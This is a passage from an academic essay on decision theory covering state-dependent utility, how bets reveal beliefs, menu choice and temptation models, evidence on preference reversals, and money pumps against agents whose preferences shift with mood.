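It would be natural to suspect that an agent whose bets don't match its beliefs is easy to exploit. Consider again the agent for which illness and health are equally likely and a dollar is worth twice as much when it is ill. Suppose it pays c dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if it is ill. It gains 1 − c if ill and loses c if healthy, so the bet is worth

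½ × 2 × (1 − c) − ½ × 1 × c.

This is zero when c = 2/3, so the agent will pay up to about 67 cents. The same calculation for a bet on being healthy gives 1/3. (We assume that the stakes are small enough not to change what a further dollar is worth in either state.)

The agent is protected from a sure loss because its two prices sum to 1. If they had been 2/3 and 1/2, someone could have sold the agent both bets for $1.17, and it would have got back only $1 in either state. The same protection holds for any set of bets. Let G be the agent's net gain from a bet if it is ill, and H its net gain if it is healthy. The agent accepts a bet only if 2G + H is at least zero. The total of 2G + H over all the bets it accepts is then also at least zero, so the agent cannot lose money overall in both states.

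Someone who knows that the chance of illness is even can still sell the agent the first bet for 67 cents and make about 17 cents on average, but loses 33 cents whenever the agent falls ill. This is ordinary insurance, in which the agent gives up some money on average to have more when money is most useful.

Nau takes such prices as the observable part of an agent's beliefs and calls them risk-neutral probabilities. Let m(s) be the value of an additional dollar in state s. The price of a one-dollar bet on that state is then

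π(s) = p(s) × m(s) / Σ p(t) × m(t),

where the sum runs over all the states t. For illness this gives (½ × 2) / (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 2/3. Ruling out arbitrage, meaning a guaranteed profit for the other party, only requires that the agent's prices fit together in this way. It fixes the product of probability and marginal utility, up to a common scale, and leaves open how the product divides between the two.

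The same product is enough for learning from evidence. Suppose the agent takes a test that comes out positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. After a positive result, its belief that it is ill rises from 1/2 to 0.8, and weighting this by the value of money gives a price of 1.6/1.8, or about 89 cents. We can get the same answer by applying Bayes' rule directly to the old price of 2/3, without knowing the agent's beliefs. Wakker and Zank suggest that the essential principle behind Bayesian updating is Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. The agent can therefore plan what to do after a positive test and still agree with the plan when the result arrives, so it is dynamically consistent.

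But some economic results need a definite probability, such as Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will buy at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is positive. Suppose an asset gains $1 if our agent is ill and loses $1.50 if it is healthy. Given the agent's beliefs, the asset loses 25 cents on average, yet the agent will buy some. Karni and Schmeidler preserve Arrow's result by choosing the probabilities that go with a marginal utility of 1 in every state. These are in effect Nau's betting rates, and at those rates the asset gains about 17 cents on average. Karni and Schmeidler do not claim that the investor believes these probabilities, and they note that the probabilities can change when the investor's wealth does.

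### When the price depends on the mood

So far a dollar received when ill has had a single value. Suppose instead that its value depends on the agent's mood when pricing the bet. The agent values it at 2 when anxious and at 1 when calm, the same as a dollar received when healthy. In both moods the agent thinks illness and health equally likely, and its mood is not evidence about its health.

The agent will pay up to 67 cents for the illness bet when anxious and will sell it for anything above 50 when calm. If it buys at 65 cents while anxious and sells at 52 while calm, it loses 13 cents whether or not it falls ill. It could lose the same amount if the calm mood came first, by taking 52 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if it falls ill and then, once anxious, paying 65 cents for a bet that cancels the promise. In each mood the prices for illness and health sum to a dollar, so no one could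 make a Dutch book against the agent in either mood alone.

An agent that learns from evidence might also buy a bet at 65 cents and sell it at 52, for instance after a reassuring test. But a trader could not have counted on that result, because bad news would have made the bet worth more than the 65 cents the trader sold it for. With the moody agent, the trader only has to wait for the mood to change. If it never does, the agent will sell the bet back at about the price it paid. This assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate its mood changes when it trades.

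An agent that cared only about its state at payoff, and forecast that state equally well in both moods, would quote the same price in each, so none of this could happen. Projection bias would bring the problem back, because the agent's forecast would then depend on its mood.

Nobody can tell from the prices alone whether anxiety has changed the agent's values or its beliefs. If a dollar were worth the same to the agent in either state, but anxiety made it believe the probability of illness was 2/3, it would quote the same 67 cents and lose the same 13 cents.

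### Recovering the beliefs

Economists usually prefer to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences rather than ask about them directly. Baccelli explains that this is partly to make sure the agent is prepared to act on those beliefs.

In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed adding imaginary choices to real ones. The agent ranks lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and ill", with the chance of each state set by someone else. Suppose that, when told to imagine an even chance of illness, the agent would give up to two dollars when healthy to gain one when ill. It apparently values a dollar twice as much when it is ill. If its real bets imply odds of 2 to 1 on illness, dividing by 2 shows that it believes the odds are even.

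The method assumes that the agent ranks prizes within each state the same way in imaginary choices as in real ones. It also yields probabilities that, as Karni and colleagues acknowledge, still depend on the stipulated chances, which are arbitrary. This seems to be because every imaginary lottery in the comparison gives illness the same chance, so the same ambiguity between belief and value remains in the imaginary choices.

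Karni and Schmeidler's original paper, which wasn't published in a journal until 2016, avoids this by letting the probability of each state vary between lotteries. This identifies the beliefs but requires stranger comparisons. Mr. Smith has to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". He can probably answer that easily, but nobody could offer him the choice, because he would have to be certain of success under one option and certain of failure under the other.

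The economist Jacques Drèze took a different approach, based on agents that can influence which state occurs. In his example, an archer who will receive $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, so we learn little from the bet about how good he thinks his aim is. But an agent with influence can also reveal what it values in new ways. Before he shoots, an archer might want to know the result of a coin toss that sets the prize, since he could then decide how hard to try. Drèze and Rustichini survey this work and give a general theorem in which the agent has a set of probabilities available to it, depending on strategies that an observer cannot see. The approach requires that the agent has some influence, so it cannot help with Mr. Smith, who can do nothing about the operation.

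Baccelli argues that when the agent has no influence over the state, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond possible choices. Some theorists have tried to use only real choices by weakening P3 and P4, which works if enough states resemble one another. But an agent might value x dollars at x in one state, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth, and then the states may have too little in common to compare bets across them. Baccelli's argument relies partly on no one having found a method that handles such a case, so it is not quite a proof of impossibility. It is still fairly persuasive, because any method that uses only bets already fails for the Mr. Smith who enjoys everything half as much. Even imaginary choices can't fully reveal the beliefs of the Mr. Smith who no longer cares about anything, though they can show that this is why he won't bet.

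Wakker and Zank list another proposal from the literature, which is to bet with outcomes whose value is the same in every state. That would work, but someone would first have to know which outcomes those are. The dollar and yen theorists each thought they knew, and they disagreed.

To recover the beliefs of an agent whose mood changes, we would have to observe its bets and ask the imaginary questions while it was in the same mood, a requirement that descriptions of these methods usually omit. If our agent bets while anxious, its bets imply odds of illness of 2 to 1. If it then answers the questions while calm, it will say that a dollar is worth the same in either state. Dividing 2 by 1 leaves the odds at 2 to 1, so we would conclude that it expects to be ill, although it thinks the chances are even in both moods.

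## How can choices show that an agent disagrees with its later self?

A change of plan doesn't by itself show that an agent disagrees with its earlier self, much as bets can't separate what an agent believes from what it values. Someone who orders fruit for next week but takes chocolate when the snacks arrive may have rejected the earlier plan. Or they may have learned something, such as how hungry they would be, that their earlier self would have wanted them to act on. The agent's choices about its own future options can help distinguish these cases, because it may give something up to keep an option open or to remove it.

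Observing only the agent's actions reveals less. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that a plan the agent drops does not show up in its later actions. An observer has to ask about the plan beforehand, compare choices from many different sets of options, or see the agent give something up to restrict itself.

### Choosing a menu first

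Economists study this with a two-stage choice. The agent first picks a set of options, called a menu, and later picks one option from it. If the agent knows what it will prefer later and agrees with those preferences, a menu is worth as much as its best option, so adding a worse option doesn't change the menu's value.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered agents for whom a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and for whom two menus combined can be better than either alone. Kreps also assumed that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing once the menu has grown. Such an agent behaves as if it were unsure of its future tastes and valued a menu M at

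V(M) = Σ p(s) × max U(x, s),

where the maximum is over the options x on the menu, and p(s) is the probability that the agent will have taste s when it chooses. This is ordinary expected utility with a state-dependent U.

The agent from the earlier example values A at 10 and B at 6 when calm, and the reverse when anxious. This time it picks its prize on the day of payout, when it knows its mood, and it has an even chance of being anxious that day. One version of the agent cares about how much it will enjoy the prize in its mood that day. A second version is calm today and ranks the prizes by its calm values, whatever its later mood, but expects to take B if it becomes anxious.

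| Menu | Value if the agent accepts its later taste | Value if the calm agent rejects its anxious taste |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 8 | 10 |
| B only | 8 | 6 |
| A or B | 10 | 8 |

The first agent would pay up to 2 to add B to a menu that has only A, and the second would pay up to 2 to remove B from a menu that has both. On the day, both agents take A when calm and B when anxious, so only their choice of menu shows that the first agent's preferences depend on its state at payoff and the second's on its state at choice. For any probability p of anxiety, the first agent will pay up to 4p to add B, and the second will pay up to 4p to remove it.

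Menu choices still cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values, because p(s) and U(x, s) appear only as a product. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) notes that existing theories of menu choice could not distinguish tastes from beliefs for this reason, and proposes observing how the agent's choice of menu changes with its information.

In 2001, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended Kreps's theory to menus of lotteries. Someone who would pay to add a lottery to a menu must think they might later want it, so choices among such menus can identify the possible tastes but not their probabilities. The theory also covers agents that want commitment, flexibility or both, as Dekel, Lipman and colleagues explain in a 2007 correction to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. In effect, some possible tastes can lower a menu's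 value.

### Paying to avoid temptation

The calm agent that pays to remove B fits a model that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. In this model, the later self chooses by its own ranking, and the earlier self values each menu by what it expects the later self to pick. But people sometimes avoid temptations that they expect to resist, and the model can't explain this when they are sure they will resist.

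Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by noon. They value a menu at

W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u is the commitment ranking, which says how good each meal is when there is nothing else to choose, and v says how tempting it is. At lunchtime the person picks whatever maximizes u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal and the one they pick.

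Let the vegetarian meal have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 6 and v = 2. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. With both on the menu, the person eats the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 8, but the menu is worth only 10 − 2 = 8. They would pay up to 2 for a restaurant without hamburgers, even though they wouldn't order one. If the hamburger's v were 5 instead of 2, they would order it, and the menu would be worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as the menu with only the hamburger.

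Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from the usual axioms, applied to menus, and a new one called Set Betweenness. It requires that if one menu is at least as good as another, the combined menu is no better than the first and no worse than the second. They acknowledge that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Someone trying to eat fruit might manage when the menu also has cake, or when it also has crisps, but find a menu with all three worse than either. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that such cases matter in practice and proposes different axioms to allow for them.

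Gul and Pesendorfer think their diner has a single ranking that stays the same between morning and noon. It ranks each meal together with the menu it came from, so a vegetarian lunch is a worse outcome when a hamburger was also on the menu than when it was the only option. Here again, describing outcomes in more detail removes the reversal. The added detail is easier to defend here than in the case of the mood in which someone buys a ticket, since resisting a craving is presumably unpleasant.

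The two accounts differ on who benefits when someone removes the hamburger. For Strotz, the morning self gains and the noon self loses. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the person has only one ranking and is better off by it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, accept that both interpretations fit the behaviour of someone who always gives in, but prefer their own partly because it makes it simpler to judge whether a policy helps people. That simplicity isn't evidence that someone holding a hamburger would agree that they are better off without it.

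### Telling the two models apart

If a Strotz agent knows its later ranking, it values a combined menu exactly as much as one of its parts, because it knows which part it will choose from. The diner's values of 10, 8 and 6 break this rule. But the calm ticket holder in the table has the same values without exercising any self-control, because it is unsure which mood it will be in.

We therefore also need to see the later choice. The diner always picks the vegetarian meal from the full menu, while the ticket holder picks B about half the time. In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) describe another pattern, in which someone values having the vegetarian meal on the menu but always chooses the hamburger. They interpret this as self-deception.

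If someone pays to avoid a temptation but reliably resists it when faced with it, that is evidence against Strotz's model. Someone who keeps giving in might follow either Strotz's model or one with self-control preferences. In their 2005 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that self-control preferences with strong enough temptations can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's model.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, looked for self-control types, people who feel temptation but resist it. According to the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*, participants watched a changing four-digit number for up to an hour and earned $2 each time they reported it correctly when prompted. They could give up payment for one of five prompts to read a story about an incredible event in someone's life. Participants ranked three menus: no story,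 only the story, and a choice between them. A quarter to a third ranked them as self-control types would. A random mechanism then gave some of these participants the choice they had wanted to avoid, and virtually all resisted the story. So, at least for mild temptations, someone may pay for a smaller menu without expecting their later self to give in.

### Why a reversal may not be a disagreement

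Many studies ask people to choose in advance and then let them choose again, rather than offering menus. Read and van Leeuwen did this with snacks. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) find in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that such data usually cannot rule out an agent that has one utility function U(x, s), forecasts its future states correctly, and chooses in advance by expected utility.

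Their main example reproduces the snack results. Suppose people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on four days out of five, but on the other day they feel gorged and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day is coming should order the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, about half order the healthy snack (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). When the day comes, only 20% want it. About 30% of people have switched from healthy to unhealthy and nobody has switched the other way, yet no one disagrees with their earlier self.

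A November 2021 draft by Strack and Taubinsky gives a version with more symmetric shocks in place of the rare but intense craving for fruit, which may look contrived. Half the population always prefers the unhealthy snack. The other half is equally likely to prefer the healthy one by 3 or the unhealthy one by 1. They therefore order the healthy one, and half of them later switch, so the share choosing the healthy snack falls from 50% to 25%.

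The general result applies when options lie along a scale and each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. A choice between two snacks always meets this condition. Strack and Taubinsky prove that if we know how the person ranks all the options in advance, we can reject time consistency only when the person ranks some pair one way in advance and the opposite way in every later state. They know of no study of revised choices with data like that.

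Even the hungry workers' choices do not rule out time consistency, because although 82% gave up the fruit they had planned on, 18% kept it. If these workers all had the same tastes and knew the odds, they must have preferred fruit on the days they kept it at least four and a half times as strongly as they preferred chocolate on the days they switched. That is possible, though impatience seems a more natural explanation. The proof shows that the data allow for time consistency, but we have to judge its plausibility on other grounds.

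Measuring the size of a bias is harder still. Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to do half of a task in the first of two sessions, but do 45% on average when the time comes, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A common measure of bias is β, the weight people give to later effort relative to effort now. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β below 1 means they favour the present. The β estimated from these data could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learn between the two choices and how steeply the cost of effort rises. Some fairly ordinary assumptions give 0.67, while other ordinary ones give 1.11, a slight bias towards the future.

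Random changes in taste seem to be large enough to matter. In a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, people's tendency to switch towards unhealthy food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency to do so on another. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation in switching.

### What else to ask

One remedy is to ask how strongly people prefer each snack. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. Later, they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead on 80% of days, and $5 to get the healthy one instead on the other 20%. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them later, which is less than the $1 they offered in advance. If an agent had stable values and correct forecasts, its advance offer would equal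 its later average.

This works only if a dollar is worth the same to them on every kind of day, the assumption that misled the dollar and yen theorists. Strack and Taubinsky suggest using money that people will receive much later, since they are unlikely to learn anything this week about what a dollar will be worth to them next year. That seems right for hunger but less safe for a mood like anxiety, which might change how much someone cares about next year at all.

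Another remedy is to record the agent's state and ask in advance for a plan that covers each possible state. If someone asks for fruit even if they turn out to be hungry, but takes chocolate when hungry, learning that they were hungry can't explain the switch. We would still have to check that nothing else relevant, such as stress or a skipped breakfast, had changed.

Neither remedy distinguishes a real disagreement from a bad forecast. A person with projection bias would also give inconsistent prices, because their advance price relies on a wrong prediction. Menu choices can help distinguish the two, because someone who merely mispredicts their appetite expects to agree with their later self and so has no reason to pay for a smaller menu.

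### A rule for reading the evidence

An agent that pays for flexibility expects that its tastes may change or that it may learn something, and on balance it is content to let its later self decide. It may still disagree with that self in some moods. Suppose the ticket holder thinks there is a one in four chance that B will turn out better than A by 4, by its present standards, and an equal chance that it will be anxious and take B when A is better by 4. These possibilities cancel out, so it won't pay to add or remove B. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) found both widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility in the same experiment, so people who change their choices don't necessarily want to be stopped.

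An agent that pays to restrict its later options expects an extra option to leave it worse off by its present ranking, either because it will choose badly or because resisting that option will take effort. The payment matters because an agent that doesn't care might accept a free restriction. Lipman and Pesendorfer report an experiment by Marco Casari in which people chose between $100 and a later $110, and 65% switched depending on how far off both payments were. Among those who switched, 61.5% committed in advance to the larger payment when this was free, but only 17.9% did so when it cost $2. The others may have been content with their later choices or may not have seen the change coming, so refusing to pay doesn't show that an agent agrees with its later self.

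If we know only that an agent reversed its choice, it may have learned something, changed its tastes in a way it accepts, made a bad forecast, or come to disagree with its earlier self. Before concluding that it disagrees, we should at least find out what state it was in when it made each choice and whether it would have paid to prevent the switch.

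## When can an agent with shifting preferences be pumped for money?

The calm ticket holder would pay 2 to remove B from a menu it will choose from later, and a trader can exploit this. If an agent ranks the same outcomes differently in different moods, and can trade in more than one mood, a trader may be able to sell it back its own ticket or charge it for withdrawing an offer of a different one. The agent can lose money whether or not it foresees the change of mood, but in different ways.

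Most of the literature on money pumps concerns agents whose preferences are cyclic and never change. Pumps that exploit changing moods have much the same structure, so we start with the cyclic case.

### Pumping a circular preference

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in prestige is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more, which is a lot of money. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, $20 more to exchange that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship,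 ending with the original contract and $60 less.

This money pump works if the professor treats each trade as the last. Suppose instead that they know all three offers in advance and reason backwards from the final one. If they held the associate contract, they would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the associate contract would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less. They would rather refuse it and keep the assistant contract, having paid only $20. They therefore make the first trade and stop, because they prefer the assistant contract to the full professorship even after paying for it.

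Many philosophers took this to show that foresight protects people with circular preferences, but Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) showed that it doesn't protect them from a trader who keeps coming back. Suppose the dean makes offers on three occasions and repeats any offer that the professor refuses. The professor will accept on the last occasion, because the dean always offers a contract that they prefer to the one they hold. They will also accept on the second, since refusing would leave them one step further back in the circle at the end, with a contract they like less. They will accept on the first for the same reason. So they make all three trades and pay $60 to end up where they began, knowing all along that this would happen.

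One objection is that the professor has to predict what they would do after refusing an offer they should have accepted. Someone who has just chosen irrationally may have little reason to trust themselves to choose well later.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with what they call the upfront money pump. An agent holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The trader makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

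1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. When it considers swapping A for B, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So when it considers the fee, it is choosing between B and A less the fee, and it prefers to pay if the fee is small enough. It ends up paying for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

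Here the agent never needs to predict how it would behave after a mistake. Suppose refusing to pay the fee were rational. The agent would then still trust its own reasoning when the next offer came and take B. But it prefers A minus the fee to B, so refusing can't be rational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump to a very long series of offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, in which the agent pays more than a million dollars at the start to keep what it already has. This requires its circular preferences to hold despite a one-cent difference at every step, however much it is already paying.

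### Preferences that stay put

In all these problems the agent's preferences are "held constant throughout", as Gustafsson puts it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz make the same assumption. The pumps are therefore designed to exploit an agent whose ranking is circular at one time, not one whose ranking changes.

Much depends on this assumption. Gustafsson points out that the agent's time slices (the agent at each moment, treated as a separate chooser) all have the same preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. There is less reason to expect this of a calm time slice and an anxious one, because they want different tickets.

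On the usual definition, preferring A to B partly means that B is not at least as good as A, so no agent can prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. The smallest possible circle of simultaneous preferences therefore has three options. But an agent whose mood changes can prefer A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, and a trader who deals with it on both days may be able to profit from the change.

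Rabinowicz describes a married couple who can be pumped for money although neither has circular preferences. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, but the husband prefers z to y. They own things jointly, and either of them can trade. A trader lets the wife swap x for y, then the husband swap y for z, and finally the wife swap z for x. If they pay a little for each swap, the couple ends up with x again and less money. An agent that alternates between two moods with these preferences can lose money in the same way.

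### Selling the same ticket twice

We can now build a money pump for the ticket holder. This agent values A at 10 and B at 6 when calm, and the reverse when anxious. It receives its prize only after trading ends. Suppose each swap costs 1, the agent's moods alternate, and it starts out calm with a ticket for A. Suppose also that it chooses naively, following whatever plan looks best now without asking whether it will later abandon that plan.

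| Mood | Trade | Ticket held | Total paid | Calm value | Anxious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Anxious | A for B | B | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Calm | B for A | A | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Anxious | A for B | B | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Calm | B for A | A | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Each swap makes the agent better off by 3 according to its mood at the time, but each pair of swaps leaves it worse off by 2 according to both moods.

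Doody gives a simpler case of the same kind, in which you pay a nickel to swap your banana for my apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody calls it diachronic misfortune when a sequence of actions leads to an outcome that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you could have reached by acting differently. The ticket holder has two sets of preferences, and the outcome is worse than an available alternative according to both.

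If trading stops after three swaps, while the agent is anxious, it has B less 3, which it values at 7. Keeping A would have been worth 6, so by the anxious ranking the agent has gained from trading. But the outcome is still dominated, because stopping after the first swap would have left the agent with B less 1, which is better in both moods.

The trader could charge more than 1. The agent would pay anything below 4 for each swap, so the trader could take nearly 8 per round trip. In general, if the calm agent prefers A by some amount and the anxious agent prefers B by some other amount, the trader can take up to the sum of the two per round trip. The trader doesn't have to know which mood the agent is in, and only needs to offer every day to exchange either ticket for the other at a price of 1.

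### When each swap buys something

The same trades can be sensible if the agent uses A and B while it holds them. Suppose the numbers now measure a day's enjoyment, and a calm day follows an anxious one. If the agent keeps A, it gets 6 on the first day and 10 on the second, for a total of 16. If it swaps to B on the anxious day and back to A on the calm one, it gets 10 each day and pays 2 in fees, for a total of 18.

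The trader earns the same 2 as before, and the agent again ends up where it started but with less money. But it has had a day's use of B while anxious, which was worth 4 more to it than a day's use of A. The agent has therefore not been pumped, though an observer who saw only the trades couldn't tell this case from a pump.

*Money pumping* draws a related distinction. In a strong money pump, the agent returns to exactly the same assets and lotteries as before, none of which has come due in the meantime, so the trader can start again. The ticket pump is strong because neither ticket pays out until the end. Something comes due every day in the daily version, so it is not a strong pump.

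An agent can still spend too much on daily swaps. If each swap costs 3, an anxious agent that thinks only about today will pay for B, since 10 − 3 is more than 6. Tomorrow it will pay another 3 to get A back, and its total over the two days will be 14 instead of 16. An agent that looks a day ahead avoids this mistake. It values each day by how much it will enjoy that day in the mood it will be in then, so its current mood doesn't change how it ranks plans for the two days, and it will stick to a plan of keeping A.

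### Paying to avoid an offer

Foresight does help the ticket holder against round trips. Suppose the holder knows that the trader will offer B while the holder is anxious and then offer A back while the holder is calm, charging 1 each time. The anxious holder can predict that its calm self will reverse the swap. Buying B would leave it with A but 2 poorer, which it values at 4, while refusing would leave it with A, which it values at 6, so it refuses.

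In another case, the last offer comes while the agent is anxious. The agent is calm today and holds A. It knows that tomorrow it will be anxious and the trader will offer it B in exchange for A and a payment of 1. It also knows that it will accept, because B less the payment will be worth 9 to it and A only 6. Today it values B less the payment at only 5.

The trader offers to withdraw tomorrow's offer in return for 2 today. The agent can pay and have A less 2, which it now values at 8, or refuse and end up with something it now values at 5. It therefore pays, and would pay any amount below 5. In either mood, the agent considers this outcome worse than keeping A, which it could have done for free by refusing both offers.

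This is the upfront pump with a preference cycle of only two options. Gustafsson notes that the pump could be shortened this way if someone could prefer A to B and B to A, but the definition of preference rules that out for one agent at one time. Because accepting either offer ends the trading, the shorter pump keeps the original's advantage that the agent doesn't have to predict what it would do after a mistake. It only has to predict that tomorrow it will act on tomorrow's preferences.

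As in the original, the loss can grow. Suppose the agent will be calm, then anxious, then calm, then anxious, and knows the trader will make the offers below. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Mood | Offer | Value if it accepts | Value if it refuses, given its later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Pay 10 and keep A | 0 | −1 |
| Anxious | Pay 7 and swap A for B | 3 | 2 |
| Calm | Pay 4 and keep A | 6 | 5 |
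| Anxious | Pay 1 and swap A for B | 9 | 6 |

Reading from the bottom up shows that the agent would accept every offer that reached it, so it accepts the one at the top and pays 10 to keep a ticket that is worth exactly 10 to it. Adding an earlier calm mood and an earlier anxious one would let the trader charge 16. Few traders could arrange anything like this, because the agent has to know and believe the whole timetable of moods and offers. But the only fixed limit on the loss is the agent's cash.

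An agent that looks ahead may also turn down free money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mention an earlier example in which someone with circular preferences forgoes a sure gain, and the ticket holder can do the same. Suppose the trader will make tomorrow's offer only if the calm agent agrees today, and will pay the agent 2 for agreeing. If the agent agrees, it will buy B tomorrow and end up with B plus 1, which it now values at 7. So it declines and keeps A, although it could have ended up with A plus 2 by agreeing today and refusing the offer tomorrow. The outcome is dominated, but this isn't exploitation because nobody profits.

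### What the trader needs

The trader depends on several things about the agent and the market, and we can see what each contributes by taking it away.

To be pumped for money, the agent must rank the same outcomes differently in different states. Suppose instead that only the agent's state at payoff affects what a ticket is worth to it, and it has a one in four chance of being anxious then. A ticket for A is then worth 9 and a ticket for B is worth 7, whatever the agent's mood during trading. If it starts with B, it will pay up to 2 for A and then stop. The trader can't charge the agent for withdrawing a later offer, because the agent doesn't expect to choose anything later that it dislikes now.

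The rankings may differ because the agent forecasts badly. Suppose the chance of being anxious at payout is one half, so that each ticket is really worth 8. Suppose also that the agent has projection bias with α = 0.5, close to the estimate from orders of winter clothes. When calm, it predicts that A will be worth 9 and B 7. When anxious, it predicts the reverse. It will therefore pay 1 to swap tickets each time its mood changes, and every round trip costs it 2, even though how much it would enjoy each prize in each mood never changes.

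However, this agent won't pay to have tomorrow's offer withdrawn, because it expects to have the same preferences tomorrow. An agent whose ranking depends on its moods, but which predicts those moods correctly, can refuse the round trips but may pay for the withdrawal. To choose between the two schemes, a trader therefore needs to know something about how well an agent predicts its own moods.

The trader must also be able to trade with the agent in more than one state. If the agent can trade only when anxious, it buys B for 1 and keeps it. This takes it from 10 to 5 by the calm ranking but from 6 to 9 by the anxious ranking, so the outcome isn't dominated. If the agent can trade only when calm, it keeps A and has no later trade to pay to prevent. Selling the withdrawal of an offer therefore requires both states, because the agent pays when calm to avoid accepting the offer when anxious.

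The pump works only if the agent has no free way to bind its later choice. If the calm agent can lock its ticket away until payout at no cost, it does so and keeps A without paying the trader. Paying the trader to withdraw tomorrow's offer also binds the later choice, so if someone else sold a reliable lock for half a unit, the trader couldn't charge more than that. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that traders can exploit a logically competent agent only if it makes its decisions one at a time. An agent that could settle today's answer and tomorrow's together would never choose A less 2 over A. Resolute choice, which means keeping to a firm plan, would have the same effect for an agent capable of it.

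To collect the fee, the trader has to convince the calm agent that tomorrow's offer will come even if the agent refuses to pay today. If the agent knows that refusing will make the trader go away for good, it refuses and keeps A.

Whether the agent should believe this depends on what the tickets are worth to the trader. If they are worth the same, the trader earns 1 by coming back and so has a reason to do it. If a ticket for B costs the trader 3 more than a ticket for A, the trader would lose 2 on the swap, and the agent might reasonably suspect a bluff. Round trips also require persistence, because someone has to be there each time the mood changes, and a trader who comes only once sells a single swap.

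Finally, the trader must know no more than the agent. A better-informed trader can exploit the agent more easily, but the loss is then no longer evidence about the agent's preferences. A trader who secretly knows that ticket A will pay nothing can sell it even to an agent with completely stable values. For an agent with moods, the relevant knowledge includes when the moods will change. If the trader knows that the agent is always anxious on Mondays and the agent doesn't, the trader may be exploiting its ignorance as much as its shifting preferences. A standing public offer to swap either ticket for the other for a fee of 1 removes this doubt, because the trader doesn't need to predict anything.

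In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) suggest that the usual version of this condition needs refining. An agent may fail to use evidence it has, and it would be odd to forbid the trader to look at the same evidence. But a trader who is much better at calculating could exploit the agent unfairly without knowing any more facts. They propose giving both sides the same evidence and the same limits on reasoning, so that the agent could have foreseen the loss. If a neurosurgeon secretly interfered with the agent's brain overnight, profiting from the change wouldn't count.

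They also discuss agents that don't know their own beliefs but can infer them from the bets they are about to accept. Similarly, an agent that didn't know its mood could presumably infer from its wish to buy B that it is anxious. This might help an agent with projection bias correct its forecast. It wouldn't help the ticket holder whose ranking depends on its state when it chooses, because knowing that it is anxious doesn't stop it from preferring B.

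### Expecting to believe the wrong thing

People can also disagree with their later selves about facts. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that present beliefs should match expected future beliefs, a rule called the Reflection principle. For example, if I assume that tomorrow I will give rain a probability of one half, I should give it that probability today.

People can have good reasons to break this rule. For example, someone who expects to be brainwashed tonight shouldn't defer to what they will believe tomorrow. But van Fraassen showed in 1984 that anyone who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book spread over time, whatever their reasons.

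Rabinowicz works through an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A person thinks there is a one in five chance that by tomorrow they will have become too sceptical about some claim, giving it a probability of one half or less. Today they think the claim would still have a probability of three quarters even if this happened. A bookmaker sells them two bets today, both fair by their present beliefs. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if they become sceptical. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if they don't become sceptical. If they do, the bookmaker buys the second bet back tomorrow for 10, which they will then consider a fair price or better.

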